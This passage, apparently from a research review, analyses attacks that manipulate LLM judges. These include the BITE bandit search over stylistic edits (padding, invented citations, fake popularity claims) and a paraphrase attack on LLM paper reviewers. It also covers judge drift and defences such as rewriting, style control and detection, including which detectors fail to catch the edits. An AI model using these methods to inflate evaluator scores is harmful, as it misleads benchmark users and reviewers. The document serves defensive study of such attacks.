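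Comparing the baselines also helps separate the effect of the edits from luck. Repeated rewriting and random choice among BITE's eight edits both keep the best of 26 scores, so luck affects both. Random choice still scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher in pointwise judging, and most of that difference probably comes from the edits.

Luck also raises the scores of both random choice and LinUCB, but the gap between them is so small that even a slight difference in how much it raises each could matter. If the versions from random choice had a true spread of 1 point and those from LinUCB had a spread of 0.8, luck would add 0.44 points to random choice's score and 0.52 to LinUCB's. That difference of 0.08 is as large as several of BITE's leads over random choice. Yang and colleagues don't report repeated scores of the selected answers from the same pointwise judge, so it is unknown whether the spreads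 differ in this way.

### Fresh scores for the winner and the original

Once the search has chosen a winning text, the auditor discards the score that selected it and scores both the winner and the original again several times. The difference between the two new averages is an unbiased estimate of the score lift, provided the judge stays the same during rescoring. Alternating between the two texts keeps server load and any drift from affecting one more than the other.

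With m fresh scores for each text, the standard error of the lift is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$$

If a judge's repeated scores for the same text have a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 points, and the winning edit and the original are each rescored m = 10 times, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is 0.22 points. These 20 additional calls nearly double the number of calls in a 26-query search, but an auditor needs them only for claims about a particular answer. For an average over many questions, one fresh score for each winner and one for each original are enough. Over 100 questions, scoring noise would add an error of only about 0.07 points to the average lift, and the number of calls would rise by about 8%.

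Fresh scores are a fair measure of an answer only if the auditor didn't also use them to choose it. An auditor who rescores the three answers left in the pool and reports the best needs another set of scores to measure that answer. Fresh scores also matter if the judge's owner switches between prompts at random as a defence, since that adds noise.

An auditor can measure the selection effect directly with a sham search, submitting the unchanged original 25 times with caching turned off and comparing the highest score with the average. If the highest score is a point above the average, a one-point lift from BITE on that answer is little evidence that the edits raised the score. The sham search also captures rounding, ceilings and sudden jumps, which the normal approximation leaves out.

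### How far versions differ

Repeated scoring can't correct for a judge that changes between the first scores and the last. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the preregistered study of essay marking, compared five pairs of model versions. Four pairs were successive releases in the same family, and the fifth was Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The average mark changed in all five, by up to 133 points on the 1,000-point ENEM scale. The same proportional change on a 9-point scale would be about 1.1 points, enough to be mistaken for a successful attack. Agreement with human markers also changed in four of the five pairs.

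In another example, from Ayyagari's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a set of answers an average of 8.33 on MT-bench's 10-point scale, and Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 7.64. These were all openly different versions, so the figures show how scores change when a tester switches versions, not how often a provider changes a model silently.

An auditor who delays rescoring may find that the judge is no longer available. During the essay study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English stages, so the English stage went ahead without it.

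The study also tested two precautions. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five changes, and detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. Recalibrating each version against human marks reduced a false decline of 133 points to 0.1. But recalibration corrected only the average. The judges' scores for individual essays still differed, and recalibration would not restore how style affected an old version's scores.

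### Separating a changed judge from a changed system

Companies often use a judge to monitor a product, such as a chatbot, and investigate when the average score falls. The product may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes the two cases with anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge scores an anchor at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the scores the judge gives them must come from the judge.

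The test works like a bet. Let y be the judge's current score for an anchor and h its human score, both between 0 and 1. Li converts the gap between them to g = (y − h + 1)/2, and takes its average at the start, g₀, as the baseline. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the judge has become more lenient. After each anchor, the gambler's money is multiplied by

$$1+\lambda\,(g-g_0)$$

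where λ is the size of the bet and depends only on earlier results. A second gambler bets in the opposite direction. If the judge hasn't changed, neither expects to make money, and the chance that a given gambler ever reaches 1/α units is at most α. The monitor can therefore check after every score without adding to the risk of a false alarm. With several scoring criteria and two gamblers for each, Li raises the threshold to keep the total risk at α.

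A similar process monitors the product's scores. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the product's scores do, or within a set number of items afterwards, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the product's scores trigger an alarm and the anchors don't do so within that window, the verdict is that the product changed. The wait is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, which may trigger their alarm first.

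Li tested this on two real changes to the judge. A switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash moved scores by only 0.03 to 0.07 on the 0–1 scale, and the method attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. It correctly attributed a stricter judging prompt in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset, where the prompt had a larger effect. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. The method's clear weakness is that it attributes the shift to the judge when the judge and the product change at about the same time, so the team may overlook a real decline in the product.

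An anchor set for auditing style should pair each original answer with an edited version, so that the auditor can track the gain from the edit as well as the score. A new version of the judge could give plain answers the same average score as before but react differently to padding or invented citations, as judges of different generations do. The auditor needs human scores to decide whether a change was an improvement, but can detect the change by comparing new scores with the judge's earlier ones.

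### Bandits that forget

A bandit can also adapt to drift by giving less weight to old results. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed two ways of doing this. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past result by γ, a number slightly below 1, in each round. If the tester tried edit b in certain rounds s and saw gains r_s, then in round t the edit has an effective number of tries N_b and an average gain r̄_b:

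$$N_b=\sum_{s}\gamma^{\,t-s},\qquad \bar r_b=\frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{s}\gamma^{\,t-s}r_s$$

The rule adds a bonus of

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{\xi\ln n}{N_b}}$$

where n is the sum of N_b over all edits, B is the upper limit on gains, which run from 0 to B, and ξ is a constant just above 1/2. When the tester leaves an edit alone, N_b falls and the bonus grows, so the rule eventually tries the edit again. Sliding-window UCB has the same aim but takes a plain average over the last w rounds and ignores everything earlier.

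Their simulation shows why forgetting old results helps. One of three arms always gave a reward with probability 0.5. Another started at 0.4, rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000. UCB1 detected the rise quickly because it had tried that arm so seldom that the arm's bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the steady arm because the other arm's average still included about 2,000 rounds at the higher rate. Both forgetting rules switched back much sooner. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) notes that the sliding window did slightly better than discounting in such tests.

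Forgetting old results adds regret even when nothing changes, because the rule has to keep retrying edits that did badly before. Garivier and Moulines proved that if a rule's regret grows only logarithmically on a stationary problem, as UCB1's does, then its regret over T rounds is at least of order T/ln T on some problem with changes. Their own rules have regret of about √(CT) for C changes, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the tester knows C and T in advance.

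LinUCB can forget in the same way. In each round, a discounted version would update the chosen edit's matrix and list as

$$A_b\leftarrow\gamma A_b+(1-\gamma)I+xx^\top,\qquad v_b\leftarrow\gamma v_b+r\,x$$

where I is the identity matrix. The other edits get the same update without the terms xxᵀ and r x, so their bonuses slowly recover. The term (1 − γ)I keeps the ridge penalty at full strength. A sliding-window version would instead subtract the xxᵀ and r x of each round that leaves the window.

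BITE's budget is too small for discounting old results or using a sliding window. For T = 25, one change and gains scaled to between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines's formulas give a discount factor of γ = 0.95 or a window of about 18 rounds. With γ = 0.95, the 25 results count as only 14.5, or about 1.8 tries per edit instead of three. An edit's bonus would then be about 1.7, which is more than the whole range of possible gains, so the rule would mostly rotate through the edits. The window would leave just over two tries per edit. *Agent57* (2020), which describes a game-playing system with a sliding-window bandit, advises a window much shorter than the full run, which for BITE would leave less than one try per edit.

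Forgetting old gains also wouldn't correct the stored scores in BITE's pool. If a judge becomes stricter by the same amount for every text, the best edit stays the same, and rescoring the pool is the right response. Forgetting is useful when the edits' gains change relative to one another. Even then, if the auditor knows when the change happened, starting again with the new version is simpler and avoids mixing results from both versions.

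### When drift matters more than noise

A BITE search on one question usually takes minutes or hours. The judge's version is unlikely to change in that time, and Zhu and Zhang found almost no difference between repeating a request on the same day and on another day. For a single search, it is therefore better to use extra queries to repeat scores than to use them for a bandit that forgets old scores.

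In a long audit, a version change matters more than noise, because noise averages out over questions and a shift that affects every score doesn't. With σ = 0.5, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 0.71 points. Averaging over 100 questions reduces this to 0.07, and over 1,000 to 0.02. The version change in Li's test would move scores by roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points on a 9-point scale. That is hard to see in one answer, but it would dominate a comparison between 1,000 originals scored in March and 1,000 edited answers scored in June.

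Drift also matters to anyone who reuses the results of a search, such as the author in Yang and colleagues' peer-review scenario. Submission cycles can be months apart, and the reviewer may run on a different model by the next one. The author, or an auditor who keeps a bandit's estimates from year to year, should first retest the favoured edits on a few familiar texts. Keeping separate estimates for each judge version would preserve the old results in case that version returns, without letting them influence a search on its successor.

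## Whether the edits preserve meaning

A score increase measures the effect of style only if the edited answer makes the same claims as the original. Several of BITE's edits change the claims by design. Yang and colleagues checked the edited answers with two automatic measures but no human raters, and neither measure can show that the final answers kept their meaning.

### What each edit changes

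BITE's eight edits change an answer's format, change its wording or add a claim. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare answers before and after a single edit and rate their similarity from −1 to 1. The table gives the average rating for each edit and shows how that edit could alter the content.

| Edit | Type of change | How the content could change | GPT-5 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | Format | Details that fit no field may disappear | 1.000 |
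| Markdown | Format | Strikethrough can mark a statement as withdrawn | 0.991 |
| Emoji | Format | A symbol can add approval or humour | 0.986 |
| Verbosity | Wording | Padding can bring in new facts | 1.000 |
| Sentiment | Wording | A neutral finding can become good news | 0.887 |
| Distraction | Added claim | The answer gains an irrelevant detail | 0.950 |
| Bandwagon | Added claim | The answer gains invented approval | 0.940 |
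| Authority | Added claim | The answer gains an invented source | 0.717 |

GPT-5 rated distraction and bandwagon edits higher for preserving meaning than a cheerful tone, although both insert statements that the original never made. It may have rated whether the original content survived, in which case additions would lower the rating only slightly. The perfect rating for verbosity is also doubtful. The helper model is instructed not to add facts, but the paper's own example of a verbose answer about the capital of France also describes Paris as a centre for art.

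If bold type raises a score, the judge is responding to layout, but if an invented book raises it, the judge has failed to catch false evidence. BITE's reported score increases mix the two. Three of the eight edits add claims, so an answer that goes through five randomly chosen edits has a 90% chance of receiving at least one of those three.

### Why cosine similarity misses a false claim

To check that a whole search preserves meaning, Yang and colleagues rely on the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the first and last answers, which averages above 0.9. But an embedding mostly reflects a text's topic and wording, so the similarity can stay high even when an edit adds an invented citation on the same topic.

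Suppose an embedding is a simple average over words and an edit adds a 20-word citation to a 300-word answer. The similarity between the original and edited answers would be 0.998 even if the citation's vector were at right angles to the answer's and equal in magnitude. BITE's embedding model also truncates its input to 256 tokens by default, so a citation at the end of a long answer may not affect the similarity at all.

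The paper's baselines show the same weakness in the similarity measure. On Arena-Hard, answers rewritten once for clarity, with instructions to add no facts, had an average similarity of 0.868 to the originals, which fell to 0.797 after 25 rounds. BITE's answers averaged 0.906, so plain rewording scored lower than BITE's mixture of formatting, padding and invented evidence. On AlpacaEval, the three averages were closer, between 0.905 and 0.926.

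*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested whether embedding similarity can distinguish faithful rewrites from false ones. For each of 8,327 texts, a language model had written a near-copy with one false fact, such as beryllium in place of magnesium, and a faithful rewrite in another style. A small embedding model placed the false copy closer to the original 99.58% of the time. Average similarity was 0.992 for false copies and 0.827 for faithful rewrites, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept the typical false copy and reject the typical faithful rewrite. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which lowered their similarity, but false copies still had higher average similarity in the quarter of cases where the rewrites expanded the text least. After training on such examples, the model still placed the false copy closer about 71% of the time. BITE used a different embedding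 model, so its exact error rate could differ.

Similarity scores also miss errors in other settings. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), language models wrote short biographies of researchers. Biographies that identified the right person had an average similarity of 0.88 to a reference text, and those that didn't averaged 0.80, but the scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate the two groups. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that embedding methods easily caught artificial errors, made by swapping answers between questions, but failed on ChatGPT's real errors, which stay on topic. A similarity check that catches artificial errors can therefore still miss edits that change a text's meaning.

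### Drift over a search

Yang and colleagues have no check that can reliably detect added claims across the whole search. GPT-5's ratings could reveal an added claim, but they cover only one edit at a time, and the embedding comparison, which does cover the whole search, can't reliably detect one.

A final answer can go through as many as 25 successive edits. If every new version entered the pool and pushed out the oldest, the last version would have gone through about 13 on average. If each edit had an independent 5% chance of accidentally changing a claim, there would be a 49% chance of at least one such change after 13 edits. Selection raises this chance, because an accidental change that makes an answer sound more impressive is more likely to survive.

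In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured one such change, a shift in how certain a statement sounds. When five language models paraphrased individual scientific findings, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the source. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. When the models paraphrased findings repeatedly, most of the change came in the first round. In radiology reports, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five.

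Telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the same certainty reduced the share of scientific paraphrases that changed the meaning from 50.6% to 40.1%. Instructing the helper model to preserve meaning is therefore weak evidence that it did. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small factual changes also accumulate when models translate a text back and forth.

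### Kaneko's controls

Kaneko's paraphrase search limits drift better because it compares every candidate with the original abstract rather than the previous version. A candidate reaches the reviewer model only if it passes two automatic tests.

The first requirement is a BERTScore of at least 0.85. BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. It can catch a missing or added sentence, whose words have no close match, but it is much less sensitive to small changes. In a 200-token abstract, one completely mismatched token directly lowers the average by only 0.005, even if that token reverses a finding. Kaneko acknowledges that BERTScore may not fully capture whether academic claims are equivalent.

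The other test limits perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, to 1.2 times the original's. This removes garbled or bizarre wording, but a fluent sentence can pass even if it is false.

Three doctoral students then compared 64 of the rewritten abstracts with the originals. They gave a 2 if the meaning was the same, a 1 if some claims or details had changed, and a 0 if the meaning was completely different. Their average scores were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as for plain paraphrases. Abstracts from PAIR, a jailbreaking method without these controls, averaged between 0.5 and 0.7, so the raters could recognise large changes.

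If no rater gave a 0, an average of 1.7 means that the rater found a difference in 30% of the abstracts. Matching plain paraphrases doesn't establish that the meaning survived, because plain paraphrases also change claims. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase, simplify or summarise academic abstracts, between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. They had not fully validated this measurement against human judgment. If LLM reviewers reward bolder claims, a search guided by their scores would favour edits that increase certainty. Kaneko could test this by reporting the lift for only the abstracts that all three raters scored 2.

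### Whether a higher score is an error

Even if an edit leaves every claim unchanged, Kaneko would treat a higher score as a failure, because a paper's scientific merit doesn't depend on how its abstract is phrased. The argument is convincing wherever a score is meant to measure something that style can't alter, such as a model's capability on a leaderboard or the correctness of a date. BITE's pointwise lift on AlpacaEval was a point higher for objective questions than for subjective ones, though one would expect the reverse if judges rewarded presentation mainly where it mattered. However, the answers to objective questions may have had lower initial scores, and so more room to rise.

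The opposing view is that presentation is part of quality, because readers can follow a well-organised explanation more easily and a judge of helpfulness should take that into account. The NeurIPS review form that Kaneko used includes clarity, and the ICLR form includes presentation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some stylistic signals are legitimate. Soumik found that judges' preference for Markdown over plain prose with the same content was strongest on technical and factual questions and weakest on creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown on mathematics and factual questions but showed no overall preference on creative writing. Headers and lists probably help more in a proof than in a story.

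Human ratings of the same pairs can help separate deserved lifts from errors. Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 73%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%. Soumik concludes that every judge except GPT-4o is biased, but the percentages alone don't prove it. If 57% of readers preferred Markdown on each pair, a judge that always sided with the majority would choose it 100% of the time. Two raters who agreed on only 53% of the pairs can't show whether this happened. An auditor needs many raters per pair, or ratings of how much better one version is.

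*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs for five style features. Reward models disagreed with the majority on about 15% of pairs that tested list formatting, but on more than half of those that tested vagueness or jargon. LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time. These results support settling the dispute separately for each kind of edit, since a higher score may be largely deserved when an edit adds lists but usually isn't when it adds padding.

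People sometimes like rewrites more than LLM judges do. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, a 2026 paper on grammar correction, people preferred rewrites to lighter corrections in 83.3% of pairs, and LLM judges in 66.7%. Those percentages seem to come from only 12 pairs, so they show little more than that this can happen.

An auditor could also score the same original and edited answers under two rubrics, one for helpfulness and one for correctness alone. If the edits raise scores only for helpfulness, the judge may be rewarding presentation as instructed, but if they still raise scores for correctness, the judge is making an error. The scores of a judge that rates ideas can change little when only the style changes. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a model rewrote 50 creative responses in a more polished or more casual style while keeping every idea, and the judge's average score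 rose by about half a point or less on a scale from 10 to 50. That test used single rewrites, though, and a search for the highest score could find larger effects.

Questions with checkable answers provide the clearest evidence. The auditor applies the same edit to correct and incorrect answers and asks the judge to score only correctness. If the edit raises a wrong answer's score above that of an unedited right answer, improved clarity can't justify the result. Yang and colleagues didn't report whether the starting answers to their objective questions were correct, so we can't tell from their results how often this happened.

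Human ratings alone aren't a sufficient standard for added claims, because raters may also trust an invented citation. Raters need time and access to sources to check the claims, and their scores should reflect what they find.

### When surface noise changes a measurement of bias

Surface changes can also distort the results of judges that measure social bias instead of quality. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 3,822 responses to questions that invite stereotypes. One question describes two employees on a double shift, one of whom was exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked stamina. The judge decides whether a response points to the first person, the second or neither. A verdict for either person counts as biased, and a verdict for neither counts as neutral.

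They then added spelling errors, made the language informal or removed punctuation, and ran each judge again on the edited responses. The table shows the effect of typos in roughly 30% of words, the level they consider closest to real user text.

| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

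Ryu and colleagues compare these counts with an even split, which random errors wouldn't produce. A neutral verdict can only change to favor one of the two people, while a verdict for one person can change to neutral or to favor the other. Given each judge's original verdicts, random changes would produce between 2.0 and 2.6 new biased verdicts for every new neutral one. The ratios for Llama and Qwen are well above what random changes would produce, Gemma's excess could be chance, and GPT-5.4 has no excess.

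With a fragile judge, typos make a collection of texts seem more biased, and collecting more texts won't average out the error. Ryu and colleagues didn't check whether the newly chosen person was the one the stereotype would target, or have people verify that the noisy text kept its meaning. Their rules never add, remove or reorder content words, but typos in a name can remove information by making it harder to tell whom a response is about.

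### What a sound edit set requires

An auditor should test format, wording and added claims separately and report a lift for each. Rule-based software can make most format changes. The auditor can then strip out the formatting and check that the remaining words match the original exactly.

A reworded answer should be compared claim by claim with the original answer, even after several edits, to check that no claim has been added or dropped and that the numbers and degree of certainty are the same. This check should come before the score query so that the bandit never learns from an invalid edit. The auditor can test the checker by planting known errors, such as a changed number or a missing "may", and reporting how many the checker catches.

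The helper model may also improve an answer while making the requested edit. Bharadwaj and colleagues controlled for this by having a model add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so both had been through the model. An auditor could do the same with padding or a cheerful tone.

Edits that add invented citations or claims of popularity belong in a separate test of fact-checking, because a search for higher scores would miss cases where a judge correctly lowers the score.

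Human raters should then compare a random sample of winning answers with their originals, without knowing which is which. If careful raters find no changed claims in 60 winners, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all winners contain one. If they find any, the auditor should report the lift again without those answers and use the failures to correct the edits before the next search.

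## Defences tested on LLM judges

A judge's owner can correct scores for style, rewrite answers before judging them, make the scores harder to learn from, or look for signs of manipulation. Rewriting answers worked best against BITE and removed most of the average lift in scores. But Yang and colleagues tested it on answers BITE had already finished editing. A search that received its scores from the defended judge might find edits that survive the rewriting.

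The table shows how hard a test each defence has faced.

| Defence | Test so far |
|---|---|
| Random choice of judging prompt | BITE searching against the defended judge |
| Style control, rewriting, detection from the judge's explanation | Finished BITE answers |
| Paraphrasing submissions, perplexity of reviews | Finished abstracts from Kaneko's search |
| Warnings, self-debiasing, style labels | Fixed edits |
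| Bias-bounded evaluation | Randomly sampled changes of format |
| Judge panels | Ordinary errors, with no edits |
| Coarser scores | BITE on pairwise verdicts, with no matched control |
| Query limits | No direct test |

### Style control

Style control estimates how much of a result comes from style and subtracts it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers to the same question. A regression predicts each vote from the two models and from the differences in style:

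$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+z^\top\gamma\big)$$

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z contains the differences in length, headers, bold text and lists, and γ gives the effect of each. The leaderboard then ranks models by β alone. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 or less for the others. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. LMSYS warned that longer answers can also be better, for example when they explain their reasoning, so the correction may penalise models for real quality.

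Yang and colleagues adapted the method to single scores. They pooled the answers from all their attacks, fitted a linear regression to predict the score from style features, and subtracted the predicted style contribution from each score. They also tried kernel regression, which can fit curves and interactions. The table gives BITE's average lift.

| Benchmark and format | No correction | Linear | Kernel |
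|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pointwise | 2.19 | 2.19 | 2.16 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Arena-Hard, pointwise | 2.41 | 2.19 | 2.17 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.51 |

The best result is a 10% reduction. Yang and colleagues conclude that BITE exploits biases too subtle for simple features to capture. Missing features, such as one for claims of popularity, may be part of the reason. But the kernel version used 18 features, including length, sentiment, citations, code blocks and emoji, which cover most of BITE's edits.

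A badly fitted regression is a more likely cause. LMSYS compares two answers to the same question and includes a term for each model. The version for BITE predicts raw scores across many questions, with no term for the question or the quality of the answer. Suppose an easy question gets a 100-word answer that scores 8, and a hard one gets a 300-word answer that scores 5. Padding either answer with 50 words adds one point. In a regression on these four scores, length has a negative coefficient because the hard question has the longer answers. The estimated effect of the padding is −0.65 points, and subtracting that increases the apparent lift from 1 to 1.65.

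The regression behind Yang and colleagues' sensitivity profiles supports this explanation. It used score changes, which cancel out differences between questions, and it did link simple features such as length to BITE's gains. A fairer test of style control would fit the correction to score changes on some questions and apply it to others.

Adding more features to the regression wouldn't stop it from removing credit that answers deserve. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji counts and sentiment to the Chatbot Arena regression, but Arena cautions that a positive tone may still correlate with better answers. Fitting the correction to randomly assigned edits would separate the effect of tone from that of answer quality.

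### Rewriting before judging

The most direct defence is to have a helper model remove the style from every answer before the judge reads it. Yang and colleagues applied this to the original answers as well as to BITE's.

| Benchmark and format | Original answer | BITE answer | Remaining lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pointwise | 6.35 → 6.29 | 8.55 → 6.67 | 0.38 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | −0.83 → −0.95 | 0.27 → −0.92 | 0.03 |
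| Arena-Hard, pointwise | 6.09 → 5.45 | 8.50 → 5.51 | 0.06 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | −1.00 → −1.14 | 0.55 → −1.07 | 0.07 |

Rewriting removed between 83% and 98% of the average lift, but errors on individual answers may be larger than these averages suggest. After rewriting, the AlpacaEval pointwise scores had a standard deviation of 2.63 for the original answers and only 0.92 for BITE's answers. If rewriting had simply undone BITE's edits, the two spreads would be about equal. Assuming that both describe variation between answers, the difference between the scores of an answer's original and BITE versions after rewriting must have a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points. Some weak answers probably kept much of their lift, while some strong ones lost points. The same pattern appears in the Arena-Hard pointwise scores, but not in the pairwise scores.

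Yang and colleagues object that rewriting costs money, can distort normal answers and removes legitimate style. They consider it unsuitable for paper reviewing, benchmarking and data curation. Rewriting takes one extra model call per answer, and a small model may be enough, since BITE's own helper was small. Original answers lost an average of 0.64 points on Arena-Hard, which would also do little harm if every answer lost about the same amount, because the ranking wouldn't change. It would matter if good answers lost more than bad ones, but the average doesn't show whether they did.

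The risk of distortion is more serious, because language models often change how certain a claim sounds when they paraphrase it, and in a scientific paper that can change the finding. The objection is weaker for chatbot benchmarks, because the defence worked well on two of them. If the rubric includes presentation, the owner could score content on the rewritten answer and presentation on the original.

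The owner doesn't need a language model to deal with formatting alone. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, and ordinary software can strip out bold type, headers and emoji without changing a word. It can't remove padding, a cheerful tone or a citation of an invented book. A rewriting model might also keep the citation, because it looks like content. A BITE search against a judge that uses rewriting would probably learn to favour the edits that rewriting leaves in place.

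Rewriting may also partly remedy a different bias, judges' preference for their own output. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that this preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B after another model rewrote the answers in a new style. Some of the preference remained, perhaps because it also depends on content.

Kaneko tried a similar defence on papers. Paraphrasing the optimised abstract a second time lowered its score, but not all the way to the original. In another test he left the abstract alone and paraphrased between one and ten other paragraphs, chosen at random. The score fell gradually as he paraphrased more of them. This can't have worked by undoing the edits, because they were all in the abstract. Paraphrasing might lower the reviewer's scores in general, in which case honest papers would lose points too. Running the same test on unoptimised papers would settle this.

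### Random judging prompts

Yang and colleagues wrote three versions of the judging prompt and had the judge use one at random in each round. BITE's average lift fell 43%, from 3.11 to 1.77. This was the only one of their defences that was in place while BITE searched.

Random prompts make gains noisier because BITE subtracts a stored score from a new one, and the two may come from different prompts. Suppose there are three prompts, and one gives scores a point lower than the middle one while another gives scores a point higher. An edit with no effect will then appear to raise or lower the score by at least a point about two-thirds of the time. With three tries per edit, LinUCB can't reliably tell a useful edit from a useless one.

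That can't be the whole explanation, because LinUCB's advantage over random choice accounts for at most about 13% of BITE's lift. A lenient prompt can keep a poor version in BITE's pool. The new prompts may also have been less sensitive to style, or may have led to higher scores for the original answers, leaving less room for a rise. Running BITE against each prompt separately would show how much of the reduction comes from the randomness.

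Random prompts make ordinary users' scores depend partly on which prompt they get. An owner could limit this problem by using random prompts for practice queries and averaging the scores from all three prompts for the official score. Returning that average for practice queries too would give a search less noisy feedback.

### Detection

Yang and colleagues tried to detect BITE's edits by checking whether the judge's explanation of each score dwelt on style. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the explanation's focus on style from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as a detection. On AlpacaEval, the detector flagged 79.5% of BITE's answers and 80.8% of the unedited ones. On Arena-Hard, it flagged 2.8% and 6.4%. It was slightly worse than guessing, and its output depended mostly on the benchmark. A judge's explanation may not mention the feature that raised the score.

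They also tried an OpenAI detector for prompt injection, in which a text contains hidden instructions to the model. It caught every injection attack and none of BITE's answers. They take this as confirmation that BITE's answers can't be told apart from harmless text. That overstates the result, because the detector looks for instructions and most of BITE's edits contain none.

Kaneko looked at the reviews instead of the papers. The more an optimised abstract raised the score, the higher the perplexity of the review tended to be. The increase was slight, and he didn't turn it into a detector with a false-alarm rate. He also measured the increase against a review of the same paper with its original abstract, and a conference wouldn't have that review.

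A mismatch between the score and the text of the review may be more useful. Kaneko found almost no relation between the rise in score and how positive the review became, so the score might be inflated while the criticism stays just as harsh. A conference could check for this mismatch without the original abstract, but it would first need to know how often honest papers show it.

All these detectors examine one text at a time. The owner of a private judge also has a record of its queries, and a BITE search leaves 26 closely related versions of one answer in that record. Looking for such clusters seems more promising than looking for odd wording, although honest authors who revise a draft would leave smaller clusters too.

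### Asking the judge to correct itself

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences that need no training. One adds a warning about a particular bias to the judging prompt. In the other, called self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for signs of the bias, and decides again. Self-debiasing improved the results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, with 500 examples for each of the seven biases. The table shows how often the judge chose the correct answer when the wrong one was longer or included an invented citation.

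| Judge and bias | No defence | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, citation | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, citation | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B, citation | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Warnings worked better than self-debiasing against invented citations. The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while self-debiasing corrected 28. When Claude reviewed its own mistakes, it usually recognised that the source was invented but still called its verdict unbiased, arguing that the answer was relevant to the question.

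These figures probably overstate the benefit. In the citation test, only the wrong answers had citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. On ordinary answers, that judge would reject correct answers that cite real sources. The test needs a second half in which the correct answer has the citation.

Both defences also work best when the owner knows which bias to expect, but an adaptive search may find one the owner hasn't thought of. Claude's accuracy on the length test rose from 94.0% to 94.8% when Yin and colleagues told it only to look for "any systematic bias", to 97.8% when they gave it definitions of all seven biases, and to 98.6% when they named the bias. Self-debiasing also needs extra model calls for every verdict.

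Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, give the judge a description of the style instead. Their add-on model labels the style of a research idea, for example as verbose or overconfident, and estimates how far that style departs from neutral prose. It then advises the judge not to reward the style. They tested the model on 600 ideas, each in 15 fixed versions. Some versions changed only the style, while others removed substance or added a logical flaw.

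The add-on reduced their measure of style bias only from 0.566 to 0.501, but it made the judge much better at recognising substance. The share of pairs in which the stronger idea scored higher rose from 50.4% to 75.9%. Among pairs in which the weaker idea had the more persuasive style, it rose from 55.4% to 89.9%. The measure may partly explain the small change in style bias, because it averages the absolute difference between two scores and so counts random variation as bias. If repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.44, a judge with no style bias would still get about 0.50. Ji and colleagues also warn against using that measure alone, because a judge that gave every idea the same score would appear perfectly robust.

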